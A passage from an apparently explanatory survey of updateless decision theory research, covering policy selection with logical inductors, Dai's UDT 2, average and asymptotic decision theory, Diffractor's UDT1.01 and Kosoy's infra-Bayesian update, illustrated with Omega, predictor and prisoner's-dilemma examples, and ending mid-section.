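The set of programs has to grow with n, or the best program might never enter it. But if it grows too fast, the agent will keep choosing programs it overrates. Suppose ten programs are each worth $5, and the early market's estimate of each is independently $1 too high or $1 too low with equal probability. The chance that at least one of them looks worth $6 is 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the agent almost always picks one it has overrated. The inductor will eventually correct its estimate of any particular program, but if new programs arrive faster than it corrects its estimates of the old ones, the agent will keep choosing new programs it has overrated.

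If the set of programs grows slowly, traders have time to exploit the mistake. When the chosen programs regularly fall short of their estimates by some amount, a trader can list every program whose estimate is within a smaller margin of the highest and bet that each is overpriced. The trader needs enough computing time to do this at the early stage, which limits how fast the set can grow. Demski thought it quite likely that a suitable rate exists, but he did not work it out.

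The agent has to explore because it never sees the results of choices it doesn't make. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and the early market predicts that taking the $10 will lead to a loss of $10. The agent takes the $5. A better-informed trader could bet on what would follow from taking the $10, but that bet is void unless the agent takes the $10. Nobody loses money on the bad price, so it can persist indefinitely. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* presents this "5 and 10 problem" as one of its two obstacles. If the agent occasionally tries a random program, the bets pay out and the price improves.

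A logical inductor can itself supply the randomness, through a statement about its own price, such as "at step m, the market prices this statement below 1 cent." Traders would buy the statement if its price were below 1 cent, because it would then be true, and sell it if the price were higher, because it would then be false. The price therefore settles at about 1 cent, and the early market cannot predict when the agent will explore, although anyone who runs the inductor for longer can look up the price.

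An agent benefits when others can foresee its exploration. Demski first sketched the two-stage idea in an earlier post, *Predictable Exploration*, where he points out that ordinary random exploration only teaches an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose a predictor leaves a prize for agents it expects to turn down a small bonus. An agent that turns down the bonus at random gets neither the bonus nor the prize, and learns that turning down the bonus is a mistake. If the predictor can foresee the experiment, it leaves the prize, and the agent learns that it does better by reliably turning down the bonus.

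If the agent explored single actions in this way, an opponent in a game could still exploit it by foreseeing that it will cooperate whatever happens. Demski therefore has the agent explore whole programs, including ones that make its cooperation depend on what it expects the opponent to do.

### Short programs with long inputs

An early market could not price every function from later beliefs to actions. But a program can be short even if its input is enormous, because it only has to read a few of the prices, and the program for the digit machine reads just one. Demski suggests in *Predictable Exploration* that an agent could gain a lot from policies that depend on a few key beliefs.

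Another short program compares one estimate for each action and takes the action that is best according to the later beliefs. An agent that chooses this program behaves just like an updateful agent in that problem. Policy selection therefore includes updateful choice as an option, and differs from it only if another policy looks better under the early beliefs.

NicerBot is a program for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation. NicerBot estimates the probability q that the other player will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability, say q + 0.01. If its estimate is accurate and q is no more than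 0.99, the other player can expect:

`1 + 2(q + 0.01) − q = 1.02 + q`

The other player therefore gains by cooperating more often, up to 99% of the time. A player who never cooperates expects 1.02, and one who cooperates 99% of the time expects 2.01. At 99%, NicerBot is already certain to cooperate, so cooperating the last 1% of the time lowers the other player's expected payoff by 0.01. Demski notes that, for this reason, two NicerBots are not quite in equilibrium, though he finds it plausible that play would stay close to full cooperation.

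The extra 0.01 keeps two such players from getting stuck in mutual defection. If each copied the other's probability of cooperating, mutual defection would be as stable as mutual cooperation. With the addition, each player's probability exceeds its estimate of the other's until both cooperate with certainty. Against a player who always defects, NicerBot earns 0.99, only slightly less than the 1 a defector would earn.

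According to *Predictable Exploration*, agents that use a logical inductor to choose single actions will defect against NicerBot, whether they reason evidentially or causally. A shrewder opponent might also train the agent to be generous by defecting until the agent tries an even more generous program. Another open question is what happens when two policy-selecting agents use different choices of f. Demski expected the difference to matter a great deal.

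### Choosing when to choose

A designer mainly has to decide how fast f should grow, balancing the need for sensible early beliefs against the risk of learning facts too soon.

Suppose n is 1,000,000. A predictor runs the same inductor for 500 steps and leaves the agent $100 only if it expects the agent to turn down a $10 bonus. The agent can reproduce the predictor's reasoning long before it has to act, so this is a version of the Agent Simulates Predictor problem. Assume the agent's beliefs about such situations become sensible after 100 steps.

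| Choice of f(n) | Steps before the agent chooses a program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of n (base 2) | About 20 | Too early: the beliefs are still close to arbitrary |
| Cube root of n | 100 | Works |
| Square root of n | 1,000 | Too late: the agent already knows the forecast |

With the square root, the agent has already passed step 500 when it chooses, so it treats the forecast as fixed. Taking the bonus adds $10 whatever the forecast was, so the agent chooses a program that takes it. The predictor foresees this and leaves nothing, so the agent gets $10. With the logarithm, the agent might choose almost any program.

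With the cube root, the agent chooses at step 100, while the forecast is still undecided. At that stage it associates programs that refuse the bonus with the $100, so it chooses "refuse the bonus, whatever I learn later." The predictor runs to step 500, so it can see which program the agent chose at step 100, and it leaves the $100. The later agent works out that the money is there and that it could have $110 by taking the bonus, but it follows the program and refuses.

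Other choices of f would also work here, since any power of n with an exponent from one-third to just under 0.45 gives between 100 and 500 steps. But a choice that works here can fail on a bigger or smaller problem. If the predictor always runs 500 steps, the cube root works only when n is at least 1 million and less than 125 million. If the predictor's running time grows with n, for instance as half the square root of n, the cube root works for every n from 1 million upwards. Demski's results are asymptotic in this sense, and assume that f grows slowly enough compared with the predictor's running time.

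A slower-growing f lets the agent act updatelessly in more cases. It will pay Omega even when the "coin" is a fairly easy calculation, provided that the calculation is still too hard at step f(n). However, the agent also takes longer to reach reasonable policies and must take wilder possibilities seriously. Demski considers this a tradeoff that a better method would not remove, but he objects that policy selection gives no guidance on how to make it. A reply in the online discussion *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* offers the rule of thumb of settling the policy as early as one sensibly can, then thinking for as long as resources allow. This rule does not specify how early is sensible, which a designer needs to know.

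Stuart Armstrong, commenting on Demski's post, asked whether the agent could look for games like Omega's at the start and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor for it to recognise such games. He also doubted that facts divide neatly into those to use and those to ignore. An agent that chooses a program doesn't have to sort facts this way, because the program can let a fact affect some actions and not others.

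### When no stage will do

In the example, the agent had a window between step 100 and step 500. If the predictor ran only 80 steps, the agent would learn the forecast before its beliefs became sensible, so there would be no window. No choice of f would help, because f would have to give a number that is both at least 100 and less than 80.

A single cutoff can also fail when the agent should choose its policy before learning one fact but after learning another. Suppose Omega's game depends on a digit that the agent's inductor will settle at step 200, but the agent won't have good beliefs about whether it faces Omega or No-mega, who rewards refusal, until step 300. If it chooses before step 200, it may adopt the wrong policy for the one it faces. If it waits until step 300, it will know the digit and see no reason to pay Omega.

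Sometimes the agent knows from the start a fact it needs to be uncertain about. Demski imagines a creator who builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after checking that it would plant them. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never exist. It can choose to plant them if it is still uncertain whether it exists when it chooses a program. If its builders have included its existence among its axioms, no stage is early enough. Every f that keeps growing fails on a puzzle called the Troll Bridge, because the agent eventually finds a proof that leads it to reject the better option.

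The likelihood of a window may depend on how the agent reasons. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* considers an agent that relies on proofs instead of prices. It would have to choose early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, and late enough to verify that the predictor's proofs are sound. The commenter thinks both conditions are very unlikely to hold at once, because a proof system has severe difficulty establishing its own soundness, let alone that of a stronger system. A logical inductor quite probably has a window, because it can learn to trust a stronger system from that system's record, without a proof.

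### Letting the agent decide how long to think

Wei Dai had earlier proposed a procedure, UDT 2, that does not use a fixed f. He described it to a mailing list in 2011 and later reposted the message in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He started from a prisoner's dilemma between two updateless agents, A and B, where B has vastly more computing time. While B is deciding, it is likely to simulate A. It then treats A's choice as known and defects.

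In Dai's solution, A rewrites itself as a new program, K. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. When B simulates A, it finds that A becomes K and will defect unless B does the same. B therefore does best to become K as well, and both cooperate.

To find such solutions, an agent has to consider which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. Dai suggests that the agent run its source of mathematical beliefs continuously and interrupt it at regular intervals. At each interruption, the agent estimates what would happen if it became each possible program at that moment. It then takes the best option, which may be to keep thinking until the next interruption.

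This would be an attractive way to avoid choosing f if the agent's first beliefs were good enough for it to choose to wait. Suppose its beliefs become sensible only after 100 interruptions, and each interruption carries an independent 1% chance that some reckless program looks better than waiting. The agent then has only a 37% chance of getting through all 100 without committing to such a program. With policy selection, the designer prevents such an early commitment by setting a minimum thinking time.

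The two procedures are otherwise close. Demski observes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that an agent using policy selection can always choose a program that thinks longer before deciding. The researcher Paul Christiano asked him what policy selection gets right that UDT 2 gets wrong, and Demski replied that he expected no such case. He thought the advantages of policy selection were its precise definition and its parameter f, which sets how updateless the agent is. Dai never fully specified UDT 2, and when he reposted it, he wrote that he was not very happy with it.

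### Judging a policy by its average

Another way to avoid choosing f is to judge policies with the agent's latest beliefs, but over many problems at once. Demski proposed this in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* and called it average decision theory. Suppose Omega repeats its game with successive digits of π. An agent that already knows today's digit can see that paying $10 will gain it nothing today. It pays anyway, because it can also see that always paying would have averaged $45 a game, while always refusing would have averaged nothing.

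The agent starts with a finite set of strategies and calculates how well each would have done on average in the problems so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another's average is higher by more than a small margin, which prevents it from switching back and forth forever. Demski proves that if each strategy's average converges and early mistakes stop mattering in the long run, the agent's own average ends up within that margin of the best strategy's. The proof assumes the agent can reliably calculate how each strategy would have done, which is an unsolved problem. The method also fails if a single early choice has permanent effects, because the agent ignores those effects.

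The greater difficulty is that the answer depends on which series the problem belongs to. If the series includes only the digits for which Omega demands money, the average return from paying is −$10, so the agent refuses, even though today's game is the same. Demski says that the series plays a role similar to the prior, since it sets the range of possibilities the agent should prepare for. A designer who adopts average decision theory has to choose a series instead of f, with no better guidance. This is one reason Demski came to prefer policy selection.

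Asymptotic decision theory, a related proposal, also works with a series of problems but tries to maximise the payoff in the current one. In *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the agent has a finite list of models of how the world responds to each strategy. It discards any model that doesn't match what has happened, then acts on the remaining model that predicts the highest payoff. If the actual payoff is lower than predicted, that model becomes less likely to pass the next check. The agent can therefore learn without exploring, and it does well in Agent Simulates Predictor. But it refuses to pay Omega, because it judges the current game by its latest beliefs.

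The agent's optimism is safe only if its list of models is finite. Suppose the models include "the button gives a shock the first n times, then a reward forever" for every n. However many shocks the agent gets, some model still predicts that the next press will bring a reward, so the agent keeps pressing.

The guarantees are also in dispute. The improved writeup gives a counterexample to a theorem in the original paper that the agent would do at least as well as every strategy in its set. In the counterexample, a hostile predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to leave, and the agent values one of the boxes at $10 for its looks. The agent switches between the boxes and averages about $5, while a strategy of always taking the plain box would average about $500. A follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, offers a proof of a replacement conjecture, but only for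 a modified procedure and under extra conditions.

### Choosing in stages

Several years later, Richard Ngo commented on Demski's post and suggested applying f twice. The agent would first run its inductor for f(f(n)) steps and use those beliefs to decide how its beliefs at step f(n) should choose a program for step n. Demski had briefly considered such a hierarchy in *Predictable Exploration* and saw that one would still have to decide which stage was the earliest to trust with any power.

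In the example with n at 1,000,000, suppose f(n) is n to the power two-thirds. The agent then has a middle stage at step 10,000, which would be far too late for its first choice. But its first stage comes at f(f(n)), about step 464, which is inside the window. There it can decide to refuse the bonus and leave everything else until step 10,000, when its beliefs are much better. If f is the cube root instead, the first stage comes before step 5, when the agent's beliefs are worthless.

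Soto, who had tried similar constructions, agreed that extra stages can help in particular cases. They better protect the agent from information that would spoil its commitments, but they leave the first decision to an even less informed agent. He argued that the general problem of choosing f is unsolvable, because having beliefs that are too chaotic means having learned too little, and losing the benefits of commitment means having learned too much. To find the right point, a designer would already have to know which information the agent should use, and that requires either having thought about everything or having been lucky with the prior.

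The example with an 80-step predictor supports his view, since no arrangement of stages can create a window where none exists. He accepts, however, that some choices of f may work better than others in the actual world, and designers can look for those. Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about what to be updateless about. He thought an AI system that was too updateless might hand control to beings that people don't believe exist, and one that was too updateful might miss chances to cooperate.

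### A method that works without explaining much

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick," but said it solved more problems at once than any other he knew of. It leaves open which things an agent should treat as depending on its choice. An outsider can ask what would happen if the agent were different, but an agent inside the problem can ask this only by going back to a stage when its own choice was still uncertain. At step 100 the forecast seems to depend on the program the agent chooses, and at step 1,000 it seems to be fixed. In Demski's view, neither stage's view is uniquely correct, so the theory gives no way to decide which one the agent should use.

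Demski was also unsure whether the agent would want to keep its design. Suppose it chooses one program for a long sequence of decisions, and partway through it would prefer a different program that is just as fast. It may not need to rewrite itself, because its present program could look up what the inductor predicts the other program would do, and do that. He thought one could probably turn this into a proof of consistency over time, at least if every program had to run within a fixed time limit.

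Even with such a proof, the agent couldn't revise its first choice. Unless the program it chose is clever enough to look for better strategies and imitate them, the agent could keep thinking for another million steps without reconsidering what it decided at step 100. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow and not want to rewrite itself, but he thought policy selection was unlikely to produce one.

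## Deciding which earlier version's beliefs to follow

Under policy selection, an agent judges every effect of its program by the beliefs it held at one early stage. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) instead has the agent judge some effects of its action by its current beliefs and others by the beliefs of a past self, with the choice of past self depending on the effect. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, worked on this while helping Demski and Soto look for a version of updateless decision theory that a computer could run.

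### Observations an agent can and cannot plan for

For Diffractor, an observation is any information that affects what the agent does, including the results of its own calculations. An observation is plannable if the agent could decide beforehand how to respond to it, as it can with the result of a coin flip. It is unplanned if the agent has no prepared response and just reacts.

Even an agent with a complete policy reacts to observations it didn't plan for. To compare policies for Omega's game, it has to estimate what each one would earn. Those estimates affect its behavior just as the coin does, but a policy that lists responses to heads and tails doesn't include responses to them. Diffractor's other examples are estimates of what the agent would gain by making a sandwich when it isn't hungry and of how its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war.

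Adding entries for the estimates makes the policy longer without solving the problem. An agent that will make ten yes-or-no observations has 1,024 possible sequences to plan for. If it also plans for ten yes-or-no results of calculation, it has more than a million. To choose among these longer policies, it needs new estimates that it also has no plan for, such as how its action in a case where it expects a gain would affect a case where it expects a loss.

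The opening post of *UDT1.01* argues that UDT1.1 only appears to avoid this. UDT1.1's prior has to contain a huge amount of information about how the world responds to each possible policy, and the theory doesn't explain where that information comes from. A real agent would have to find out which commitments turn out well in its world, so it would have to learn how to be updateless. Diffractor therefore sets the modest standard that thinking more shouldn't leave the agent worse off. However it uses unplanned information, it should do at least as well as it would by committing to an action based on plannable information alone.

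### When it pays to wait

Suppose action A yields 10 or 0 with equal chance, and action B always yields 4. An agent that chooses now picks A, which is worth 5 on average. If it first learns what A will yield, it can take A in the good case and B in the bad one, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. This is the value of free information again, and Diffractor argues that a logical inductor will eventually reach the same view about further thinking:

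`E_now( max over a of V_later(a) ) ≥ max over a of E_now( V_later(a) ) = max over a of V_now(a)`

Here V_now(a) and V_later(a) are the agent's estimates of action a's value before and after the extra thought, and E_now is its present expectation. The inequality holds for the same reason as in Good's theorem, and in the example it becomes 7 ≥ 5. The equality requires each present estimate to equal the expected later estimate, which logical inductors are sure to achieve only in the limit.

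The formula compares estimates. To conclude that it should wait, the agent must also assume that deciding on an action now is worth no more than the value it expects its later self to assign to that action. Diffractor considers this assumption the most dubious step in the argument.

An observer of limited intelligence can make the assumption false. For example, an observer might see a commitment the agent makes today but be unable to work out what the agent will do tomorrow. If this observer pays 3 for a visible commitment, committing to A now is worth 5 + 3 = 8. Waiting is still worth 7, so the agent should commit. The same is true for any payment above 2.

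A more capable observer that could foresee tomorrow's choice would cause less trouble, because the agent could still earn the reward tomorrow by being the kind of agent that reliably chooses A. The agent also does better to commit when it can predict that its later estimates will be wrong, much as someone who expects to misjudge whether a fourth drink is a good idea may set a limit before the party.

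### Which past self to consult

Diffractor separates an action's effects by where they occur. Effects on the future are the ordinary kind, such as what the agent can no longer buy once it has paid Omega. The agent judges these by its current beliefs, which are the best it has.

An action can also affect earlier events if somebody predicted it, although nothing travels back in time. For example, a bank might scan customers' brains and lend only to those who would repay. A borrower's later decision about whether to repay then affects whether the bank made the loan. Diffractor calls this a retrocausal effect. To judge it, the agent uses the beliefs of the past self who stood to gain or lose from the prediction, which here is the customer being scanned.

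Finally, an action can affect branches that the agent is not in, because somebody responds to what the agent would have done in a different branch. Diffractor calls these effects acausal. In *One Night Ultimate Werewolf*, a party game with secret roles, Scott Garrabrant refuses to answer questions about which team he is on. If he answered as a villager, he would also have to answer as a werewolf, and someone good at detecting lies would catch him. His silence as a villager protects him in the games where he draws the werewolf card. For effects like this, the agent uses the beliefs of its latest earlier self that did not yet know which branch would occur. In this example, that is Garrabrant just before he looks at his card.

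The reason for picking that self is easiest to see with dates. Suppose Omega tosses its coin on Tuesday at noon, the agent learns an hour later that it landed heads, and Omega asks for the money on Wednesday. The agent could consult any of several selves about the prize on tails:

- On Monday the agent could have committed itself to pay. But it would have preferred to leave the matter until Tuesday morning, when it would know more and could still commit.
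- By Tuesday afternoon the agent knows the result and regards the prize as lost. The Tuesday-morning self would not want that reasoning to decide the matter.
- Its future self may know better still, but the agent doesn't have access to those beliefs yet.
- A self in the tails branch has no power to bind the agent in the heads branch. If the coin is a digit of π, there may not even be a fact about what the agent would have believed had the digit been different.

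That leaves the Tuesday-morning self, which was the best informed of the selves that had a view about the effect and could still commit the agent to bringing it about.

Diffractor's rule improves on a single cutoff. If one of Omega's games depends on a digit that the agent's inductor settles at step 200, and another on a digit it settles at step 5,000, policy selection has to fix its program before step 200 to pay in both. Under Diffractor's rule, the agent judges the second game by its beliefs from just before step 5,000. But the rule doesn't help an agent that learns things in an unlucky order. In the earlier example with No-mega, the latest self that didn't yet know the digit also had poor beliefs about which being it would meet.

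When Diffractor derived the rule, a term appeared that was not in the first version. It corrects for mistakes that an earlier self expected the later self to make, in particular overlooking the special power of an early commitment. If an earlier self expects the later self to overlook a benefit of 3 from choosing A, the correction adds 3 to A's score.

### Why an early commitment can give way

The agent adds these effects together, so no past self has a veto. In Omega's game, let c be what it would cost the agent to hand over the $10, by its beliefs when Omega asks. Before the toss, it believed that being a payer would bring $100 on tails. The value of paying is then:

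`0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × $100`

Normally c is $10, the total is $45, and the agent pays. But if the agent has just worked out that it needs its last $10 for the fare to an appointment worth $150, the total falls to −$25 and it refuses. An agent that had fixed its policy before the toss without thinking of this case would pay. Diffractor compares such weights to a promise made when one life was at stake, which may have to give way if the whole world is at stake. If a cleverer plan would both save the world and keep the promise, the agent should adopt it as long as the extra sacrifice is less than one life.

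This flexibility is a disadvantage in the Chicken example. An opponent who yields only to absolute commitments, such as throwing away the steering wheel, may not yield to a driver who would swerve for a good enough reason. An agent that adds up weights can still refuse to swerve in almost every case, but unlike an agent with a fixed policy, it can't guarantee that it will always refuse.

Weights can also be so large that the agent never escapes its early mistakes. To study this, Diffractor defines the influence of one situation on an event elsewhere. If changing the agent's action in situation h changes the probability of the event by 3 percentage points, the influence of h on it is 0.03. As a rough guide, ordinary consequences determine the agent's action when the prior probability of h is larger than the influence of h on the agent's starting point, and the early self's beliefs determine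 it when the influence is larger.

This works well only if the influence of later actions on the start shrinks quickly. After 20 fair coin tosses, the agent is in a situation that had a prior probability of less than one in a million. If its early self believed that its action there could shift something at the start by 0.03, that belief would outweigh everything the agent has learned since. The worst case is an environment that rewards one exact policy and punishes any departure from it. However much evidence the agent gathers there, it still believes that departing from the policy now would ruin things at the start.

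No procedure can do well in every environment of this kind, since for each policy there is an environment that rewards only that policy. Diffractor therefore considers only strong locally affine environments, in which the probability of each next observation is a constant plus a separate contribution from the agent's choice in each situation. Changing one choice then has the same effect on that probability whatever the other choices are.

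This limits the total influence on an observation, which is easiest to see when there are two actions. If every choice is first set to raise the observation's probability and then set to lower it, the difference between the two probabilities is the sum of all the influences on that observation. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 1.

The agent therefore defers to its early self at most once in expectation. It defers only in situations whose influence is at least as large as their prior probability. The expected number of such situations it meets is the sum of their probabilities, which is at most the sum of their influences, which is at most 1. This expectation is taken over the prior, so the agent might still defer for a long time in a course of events that was very unlikely under the prior.

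### Kosoy's update

Diffractor's rule has a forerunner in which the earlier and later agents agree exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Filan 2021), developed it with Appel as part of the theory of infra-Bayesianism. Diffractor and Kosoy claim in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that the theory leads naturally to an implementation of UDT. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published the same kind of update in 1993.

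An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It calculates each policy's expected utility under every hypothesis, takes the lowest result as the policy's value, and chooses the policy with the highest value. Because the agent still averages over chance events within each hypothesis, a small risk of disaster doesn't automatically outweigh everything else. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, by Brittany Gelb, develops the theory for the simple case in which the hypotheses form a closed, convex set of probability distributions.

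After an observation, an ordinary Bayesian agent discards the cases in which it would have observed something else. Under Kosoy's update, the agent keeps two extra numbers for each hypothesis e. With h for what the agent has observed:

`λ = probability of h under e`

`b = probability of not-h under e × expected utility if not-h`

`value of a plan = lowest, over all e, of [ λ × E( u | plan, e, h ) + b ]`

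The number λ is the probability of reaching the present situation, and b is the expected utility from not reaching it. With these two numbers, the later agent calculates the same total as the earlier agent, so both rank the remaining plans in the same order.

In each hypothesis, the world responds only to what the agent does, and not to what it would have done. Yet the agent can handle Omega, because the hypothesis that gives the lowest value can differ from one policy to another. Suppose one hypothesis is that Omega has predicted payment and another is that it has predicted refusal. Kosoy and Appel add an imaginary reward, which they call Nirvana, for proving a prediction wrong. It ensures that a mistaken prediction is never the worst case. If Nirvana is worth $1,000, the policies have these expected values before the toss:

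| | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent pays on heads** | $45 | $500 | $45 |
| **Agent refuses on heads** | $550 | $0 | $0 |

For each policy, the worst case is the one in which Omega predicted correctly. Once the coin lands heads, λ is 0.5 under both hypotheses. The number b is 0.5 × $100 = $50 if Omega predicted payment and $0 if it predicted refusal. The later agent calculates:

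`pay: lowest of 0.5 × (−$10) + $50 and 0.5 × $1,000 + $0 = $45`

`refuse: lowest of 0.5 × $1,000 + $50 and 0.5 × $0 + $0 = $0`

The agent calculates the same $45 and $0 as before the toss, so it pays. If it had discarded b and raised λ to 1, it would have compared a loss of $10 with no loss and refused. The opening post of *UDT1.01* suggests a general reason for the connection. Reasoning about the worst case is like playing against an opponent who has some ability to react to one's policy, so it resembles dealing with a predictor.

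To calculate b, the agent has to know how it would have behaved in the situations it didn't reach, but it doesn't need to have decided what to do from now on. Working out how it would have behaved is easy in Omega's game, where the agent has no choice to make on tails, and much harder for an agent with a long and varied life.

For an agent that grows, a more serious limitation is that the guarantee only ensures agreement with the early self. If the early self's hypotheses were poor, the later agent will still agree with them. Diffractor keeps Kosoy's accounting but lets the agent judge three kinds of effect, each by the beliefs of a different self. Effects on the past correspond to changes in λ, effects on other branches to changes in b, and effects on the future to what happens after h.

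### The procedure and its cost

Diffractor promises an algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but the page of the sequence lists only the first five. Those posts describe the decision rule and the reasoning behind it. In each situation, the agent:

1. estimates what it would do in other situations, and how a small increase in the probability of each available action here would change its expected utility;
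2. judges the effects on the future, the past and other branches by the beliefs of the appropriate selves, and adds the correction for expected mistakes;
3. takes the action with the highest total.

It may seem reckless to take an action outright because doing it slightly more often would help. Diffractor illustrates why it can work with a game in which the agent may accept a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, the same probability with which the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is:

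`0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²`

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. An agent that believes it fights less than a quarter of the time calculates that it should fight a little more, so it fights. If it believes it fights more often, it takes the safe option. A logical inductor predicting this behavior can't settle on a probability clearly above or below 1/4, so its estimate stays near 1/4 and the agent ends up fighting about a quarter of the time. The self-referential statement that supplied random exploration for policy selection works the same way.

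An agent can respond to a plannable situation by running algorithms on unplanned information. Diffractor proves, under certain assumptions, that whichever way the agent does this, mixing in a little UDT1.01 does at least as well as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. Diffractor calls the assumptions "concerningly strong" and intended to discuss them in the sequence.

A rule that finds the best small change can still miss a better policy that requires several changes at once. In the button game, for instance, it can fail to coordinate on green, as UDT 1.0 does. Diffractor knowingly gives up this kind of coordination and aims for a policy that no small change would improve. Diffractor hopes that a realistic agent has so many ways to adjust its policy that it will seldom get stuck at a bad one.

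In return, the agent has far less to calculate. With two actions, two possible observations at each step and ten steps, the agent may have to act in 1,023 different situations, so UDT1.1 has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare. If the environment is locally affine, describing how each situation affects every other takes roughly two million numbers. The agent can reduce this to roughly two thousand by tracking only how its later actions affect the probabilities and expected utility at its current position.

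That last saving is possible because an agent can know that a habit helps without knowing exactly where. For instance, it might have learned that refusing to reveal secrets tends to benefit it, even though it can't list the situations where refusing helps. It can then use one number for the average benefit instead of a long list of particular effects.

The total still doubles with each step, which makes the method impractical for long tasks. Diffractor suggests grouping similar situations so that the number of groups grows much more slowly, but knows of no principled way to form the groups.

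### Early beliefs about questions nobody had asked

To consult an earlier self, an agent has to know what that self believed about the question, but often the earlier self never considered it. On any given day, an ordinary logical inductor assigns sensible probabilities to only a limited number of statements, and a later agent may need its early beliefs about any of an exponentially larger number. The fifth post of *UDT1.01* proposes that the early self leave behind a procedure for answering questions instead of a list of beliefs.

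The designer then has to decide how long the procedure may think. With unlimited time, it would compute the digit of π in Omega's game and see no reason to pay, but with no time at all it couldn't understand the question. Diffractor proposes allowing time in proportion to the length of the question. Asking about the quadrillionth digit takes only slightly longer than asking about the trillionth, so the procedure might get 15 seconds instead of 12, which doesn't help it compute the digit. But if Omega uses a sequence that simply alternates between 0 and 1, the procedure can work out the answer almost immediately, so the agent keeps its money.

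One commenter objected that the difficulty of the calculation doesn't matter, only whether Omega did the calculation before making its offer and whether it would really have paid. Doubts about these two points affect whether the agent should pay, but an agent that trusts Omega completely still needs to know which of its past beliefs to apply.

Ordinary inductors can't answer questions one at a time, because a trader may base a bet on the price of any other statement. To find one price, the agent would have to find them all. Diffractor imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, in which each statement has a room on the floor that matches its length. Traders carry money up from the ground floor. They may look at current and past prices on their own floor and the floors below, but not on higher floors. The agent then has to work out only finitely many prices to answer a question. A trader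 can't overspend, since on each floor it has only the money it brought up or left there the day before.

The restriction on looking upwards blocks some trades that the theory relies on. If today's prices imply that later estimates of an action will average 7, but the action itself is priced at 5, a trader would normally profit by correcting the price. In the hotel, the statement about later estimates may be on a higher floor, where the trader can't look. Merging the lower floors allows some of these trades but not all. Diffractor had used a trade of this kind to argue that an agent would want to rewrite itself to follow UDT1.01, and has not found a way to repair the argument.

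Another problem is that traders can move a price by risking a fraction of a cent, so they could easily make the agent's actions in a great many situations seem to have a large effect on its past. Beliefs like these tie an agent permanently to bad early decisions. Diffractor suggests having traders bid in an auction for the right to set the estimates of influence, so that a trader with limited money could not claim that every situation matters greatly. Nobody has worked out how to run such an auction inside a logical inductor.

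Even a working auction would not make the early beliefs good at every distance. A trader correcting prices on very high floors has to wait a very long time to get its money back, and can't correct anything else in the meantime. Diffractor is nearly certain that on a typical late day n, prices can be sensible for statements up to any fixed multiple of n in length, but does not recall the exact theorem. Far beyond that, the early beliefs will be worthless. A design therefore has to make the early selves expect almost no influence from the distant future, so that an agent there can disregard them and consult a more recent self.

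## Correcting poor starting beliefs without giving up commitments

Diffractor's agent can disregard an early self whose beliefs about a distant question are uninformative, as long as it has a better-informed self to consult. At the start it has none. A logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything, so an agent that follows them may be keeping commitments based on noise. But if it drops every early belief as soon as a better one comes along, it becomes an ordinary updateful agent and refuses to pay Omega. A designer has to let the later agent overrule the early one on some matters and not on others.

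### A coin of unknown bias

To show the behavior they want, Demski and colleagues change Omega's game so that the agent starts with a poor estimate but sees evidence before the toss. Omega uses a biased coin, and under the agent's prior, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration, then makes the toss that counts. As before, it asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it pays $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

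The right policy depends on what Omega imagines when it makes that prediction. Suppose it holds the demonstration fixed, and considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses and then a final head. If h is the chance of heads given the demonstration, paying is worth:

`(1 − h) × $100 − h × $10 = $100 − $110h`

This is positive when h is below 10/11. With a uniform prior over the bias, an agent that has seen k heads in n tosses should put the chance of another head at (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives these results:

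| Demonstration | Chance of heads | Value of paying | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 heads in 10 tosses | 10/12, about 83% | $8.33 | Pay |
| 19 heads in 20 tosses | 20/22, or 10/11 | $0 | Either |
| 20 heads in 20 tosses | 21/22, about 95% | −$5 | Refuse |

Now suppose Omega ignores which demonstration the agent saw. On tails, it pays $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would pay, across every demonstration the agent might have seen. The agent should then always pay, even after twenty heads in a row.

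Under the prior, a run of twenty heads has a probability of 1/21. A policy of paying after such a run costs $10 when the final toss is also heads, or about 45 cents on average. If Omega holds the demonstration fixed, the policy earns something only when twenty heads are followed by a tail, for an average gain of about 22 cents. If Omega averages over demonstrations, the same policy raises the chance of a prize by 1/21 whenever the final toss is tails, whatever came before it, for an average gain of $2.38.

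The agent uses the same uniform prior in both games and never updates it. It acts as if it had updated on the demonstration when Omega holds the demonstration fixed, but not otherwise. An updateless agent can recover from a poor start this way. If the coin lands heads 99% of the time and Omega holds the demonstration fixed, an agent that stuck to its first estimate of 1/2 would lose an average of $8.90 a game. The agent in the example stops paying once it has seen enough heads.

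### When a branch can be judged by itself

Demski and colleagues generalise the point with a standard identity. Let φ be a statement about the agent's policy, such as "I pay after twenty heads", and let o range over a set of observations of which exactly one will occur:

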